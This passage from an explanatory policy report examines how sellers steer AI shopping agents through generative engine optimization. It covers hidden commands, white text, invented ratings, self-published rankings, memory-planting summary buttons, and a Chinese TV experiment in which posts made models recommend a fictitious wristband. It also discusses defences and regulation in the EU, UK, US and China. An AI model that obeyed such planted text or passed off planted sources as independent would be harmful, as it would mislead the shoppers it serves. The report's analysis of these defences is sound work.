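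None of the marketplace policies that Davidson and colleagues surveyed forbids content designed to manipulate an agent. A rule against only commands and hidden text in listings would have almost no effect on honest sellers. A broader ban on text written for machines would also prohibit the "conversational attributes" that Google invites retailers to add. To stop claims like "does not contain blizyester", a marketplace could ask sellers to show that the substance exists and is found in similar products. But a small soap maker might drop a true and useful claim to avoid the paperwork, which a large company could handle easily.

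Developers can separate retrieved text from instructions. For example, one model that can't buy anything could read the listings and pass on only prices, weights and other facts to the model that makes the choice. This would put sellers at a disadvantage if their products are hard to describe in such facts. The separation would also do little against false evidence, which newer models handle much worse than hidden commands. Developers therefore have to check sources as well, for instance by counting several pages with the same owner as one source. Giving less weight to new sites and unknown brands would add protection, but it would also disadvantage honest newcomers.

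Asking the shopper to confirm before payment prevents purchases she never wanted, but it also loses some sales because shoppers abandon them at the last step. It protects only weakly against steering, because she sees only the product the agent has already chosen, and even a warning and labels did little in the Princeton book trial. A confirmation screen would help more if it also showed the agent's second choice and the claim that led the agent to rank it lower.

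After a company deletes its false article, copies on other sites and in caches can keep reaching AI answers, as 陈 and 朱 (2026) point out in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*. The two competition-law scholars from Nankai University want the company to contact those sites itself. They would judge the result by repeated tests over time rather than by one answer without the false claims. They also want sellers, platforms and AI companies to keep records of what they published or removed.

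### Google's spam policy

Google's definition of spam includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google added this clarification on 15 May 2026, and it covers both AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). The update applied existing rules rather than creating new ones.

Several of those rules apply to methods that sellers use on agents. Google forbids white text on a white background, text that a site shows only to search engines, and large numbers of pages that add little for readers, whether a person or an AI wrote them. It also forbids buying an expired web address mainly to rank poor content higher. A seller may not give away a product in exchange for a review with a link, unless a tag marks the link as one Google should not count. Google does allow text inside tabs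 and text meant only for screen readers.

Google uses automated systems and sometimes human reviewers to find violations. It can rank a site lower or remove it from the results, but this doesn't compensate anyone who bought the product. The penalty also applies only to Google's results, so a page it removes may still influence agents that don't rely on them.

The ranking site that favours F would be a difficult case. It has no hidden text, and one small site isn't mass production. Google could still treat it as an attempt to manipulate AI answers, but would have to infer that purpose from evidence such as the shared contact address.

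The policy also affects auditors because it forbids automated queries to Google without permission, including those that check rankings. A consumer group would need Google's consent to send AI Mode 1,400 automated requests, and so would a seller testing its own descriptions in the same way.

### The law in late 2026

Laws on deception mostly protect people, and it is unclear how they apply when only software reads the deceptive text. The table therefore gives likely readings of general rules, not settled law.

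| Law | Does it cover a true statement written only to mislead software? | Who is responsible when the agent buys? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, current directive | Probably, if the agent passes the deception on to the shopper; otherwise unclear | National law decides |
| EU, proposed Digital Fairness Act | Still unclear | National law decides, but operators would have new duties |
| UK | As in the EU; official guidance doesn't discuss it | A business answers for the agents it uses with customers |
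| United States | Possibly, if the overall impression misleads a reasonable consumer | The shopper is usually bound by the contract; claims against others depend on the facts |
| China | Disputed | Scholars propose dividing liability by control, benefit and fault |

**European Union.** The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive remains in force. It covers misleading conduct before, during and after a sale, and it applies to sellers outside the EU who target consumers inside it, as the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. This proposed law, published on 11 November, would replace the directive but keep most of its content.

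The proposal keeps existing rules under which a true statement can be misleading. According to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a practice is misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer and lead her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made. Suppose an agent tells a shopper that one shampoo is safer because it contains no blizyester, and she buys it. The seller has arguably deceived her through the agent. But if the agent buys the shampoo without telling her why, no consumer has read or heard the claim.

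In that situation, much depends on whether the agent's decision counts as the consumer's own. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the Irish law firm William Fry, finds that the proposal doesn't settle this. Article 10 would ban interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers, but it doesn't mention sellers who manipulate an agent, for instance with instructions hidden on a product page.

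The proposal's rules for operators are more useful. Under Article 26, a company that provides a buying agent would have to ask the consumer, on first use, whether she wants to confirm every purchase, only some, or none. If someone pays the company for proposing a purchase, or the company has a conflict of interest with the seller, it would have to disclose this and get her confirmation each time, even if she had chosen to confirm none.

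That rule could affect the commissions that Shopify offers to agents' operators. CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* reports that, according to the law firm Bristows, it isn't clear whether a commission due only after a completed sale counts as payment for "proposing" a purchase. If it doesn't, an operator could take the commission and let its agent buy promoted goods without asking, unless the commission counted as a conflict of interest.

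The proposal leaves the validity of contracts to national law, so 27 legal systems would determine who bears the loss when an agent misunderstands an instruction. But its recitals confirm that consumers keep their rights when they use an agent. William Fry points to Article 34, under which courts and authorities could order companies to disclose how an online practice works. Such an order could reveal a sponsor's instruction.

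Consumers, consumer organisations and competitors could all sue, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026). Competitors may matter most, because C's maker has more reason than any single shopper to pay for a proper test. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, but only in cases that harm consumers in at least two thirds of member states, together making up at least two thirds of the EU's population.

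None of this will happen soon. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog published *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) the day after the proposal, when the European Parliament and the Council had not yet taken positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the final law enters into force.

**United Kingdom.** In March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance titled *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. According to the guidance, a business is responsible for its AI agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed the agent. In one of the CMA's examples, a service that finds deals for customers should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and what links it has with suppliers. Businesses that break consumer law risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

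This guidance isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* notes, though the consumer law behind it is. The guidance would help a shopper misled by a retailer's own agent, but it doesn't discuss sellers who manipulate an agent working for the shopper. The CMA has so far concentrated on research and guidance, according to Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law*.

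**United States.** Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive practices. The FTC treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. A literally true claim can be deceptive if it creates a false overall impression. As in Europe, the law covers misleading consumers, so a claim that reaches only an agent is a harder case than one the agent repeats to the shopper.

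The FTC's rules on reviews fit planted sources better. Its endorsement guides call for reviewers to disclose payments and free products. Its rule on consumer reviews, in force since October 2024, bans fake reviews, including ones written by AI. It also bars a company from falsely claiming that a website it controls provides independent reviews of products that include its own. If F's maker runs the ranking site and presents it as independent, this rule appears to apply whether people or agents read the site.

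Shoppers will usually be bound by purchases their agents make. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed its actions. An appeals court took a similar view of website access in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet agent shops in Amazon's store. William Fry reports that the court treated the user directing the agent as the person accessing Amazon's systems under a federal computer-crime law. The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction and didn't settle who pays for a bad purchase.

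### Fines in China

China has already punished companies for trying to manipulate AI answers. On 15 March 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV brought the issue to a wide audience by showing an experiment on its annual consumer-rights programme. *315晚会曝光AI“投毒”灰产链，暴露大模型背后算法高危漏洞* (陈, 2026) describes how an industry insider used commercial GEO software to promote an invented smart wristband with "quantum entanglement sensing". Two hours after the software posted two articles, an AI model repeated the invented features to someone who asked about the wristband. After 11 more posts over three days, two models recommended it to people who asked for a health wristband without naming one.

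Chinese regulators then fined at least two GEO companies. IT之家's *给 AI 植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家 GEO 服务商被市场监管局处以 5 万元罚款* reports that regulators in Shenzhen fined a small GEO company 50,000 yuan, about $7,000. The company had tested what AI models prefer to cite, invented industry ratings and posted them on several social platforms. The regulators treated this as false advertising under China's law against unfair competition. In June, regulators in Beijing's Chaoyang district fined another GEO company the same amount. It had claimed a score of 99.6, a 49% market share and a 99% renewal rate on its website.

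Both companies made false claims, so the cases don't show what would happen to a seller who misled an agent with true claims. The fines are also small enough that a seller who expected a large gain in sales might risk one, although the publicity could cost more than the fine.

Chinese lawyers disagree about what existing law covers. In 陈's article, the lawyer Shen Cheng says no rule settles whether feeding content to an AI system counts as advertising. He thinks GEO companies could be liable to misled consumers, as could AI companies that knowingly tolerate such content. 陈 and 朱 consider existing law adequate for invented ratings. They think a regulator doesn't have to prove that an AI system cited the ratings or that anyone was deceived.

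They set a higher standard for the separate charge that a seller disrupted an AI service, since a wrong answer doesn't by itself prove disruption. They recommend repeated tests at different times, along with records of what the seller published and when. Yet the Chaoyang regulators said the invented figures had interfered with the normal operation of AI search products. If other regulators reason this way, one false web page might be enough to support the charge.

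陈 and 朱 would base each company's liability on how much it controlled, gained, could foresee and did wrong. They would hold a seller mainly responsible if it ordered the false claims or knowingly allowed them, and a GEO company responsible if it invented them or knowingly helped. In their view, an AI company that cites a false page should be neither fully liable nor automatically immune.

### Where ordinary competition ends

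Marketers have a good case that most GEO is ordinary competition. Sellers have always presented their goods to suit whoever is choosing, and an agent can't recommend headphones for glasses wearers if no listing mentions glasses. A seller who refuses to write for agents may lose to one who does, even if the first seller's product is better. 陈 and 朱 accept much of this. They see no offence in publishing true, verifiable information to win recommendations, and they wouldn't infer an offence merely because a company repeats that information often.

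A marketer writing in Search Engine Journal divides ways of steering AI agents into grounding, shaping and poisoning. Grounding gives the agent evidence it can inspect, including the product's limits. Poisoning influences the agent without the user's knowledge, such as when a summary button plants a note in her assistant's memory. Shaping falls between the two and uses visible but slanted content. For example, Shopify published dozens of its own rankings of e-commerce platforms that put Shopify first, and ChatGPT cited them as evidence when it recommended Shopify.

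Readers can still learn something from Shopify's rankings, if only what Shopify considers its strengths. A shopper who sees that Shopify wrote them can discount them. They become more harmful when an agent presents them as independent opinion. Responsibility for that is hard to divide between Shopify and the operator whose agent failed to detect the source.

The marketers' argument fails when the content informs neither the user nor the agent. Commands to the agent fall in this category, as does "does not contain blizyester", which is true of every product and so can't help anyone choose. If sellers compete with such sentences, shoppers don't get better products or information.

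*On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization* (Ge, 2026) proposes four standards for lawful GEO: truthfulness, transparency, legitimacy and proportionality. The blizyester sentence shows why truthfulness alone isn't enough. The other three leave more room for judgement, so sellers would struggle to predict how a court might apply them.

Claims that are accurate but selective are the hardest case. Suppose F's maker pays for fifty accurate articles about how comfortable the headphones are with glasses, and none mentions that they let in more noise than C. 陈 and 朱 would ask whether the campaign as a whole misleads, and whether evidence links it to the agents' answers. But advertisers have always left out their products' weaknesses, and a rule strict enough to stop F's maker would also catch much ordinary advertising.
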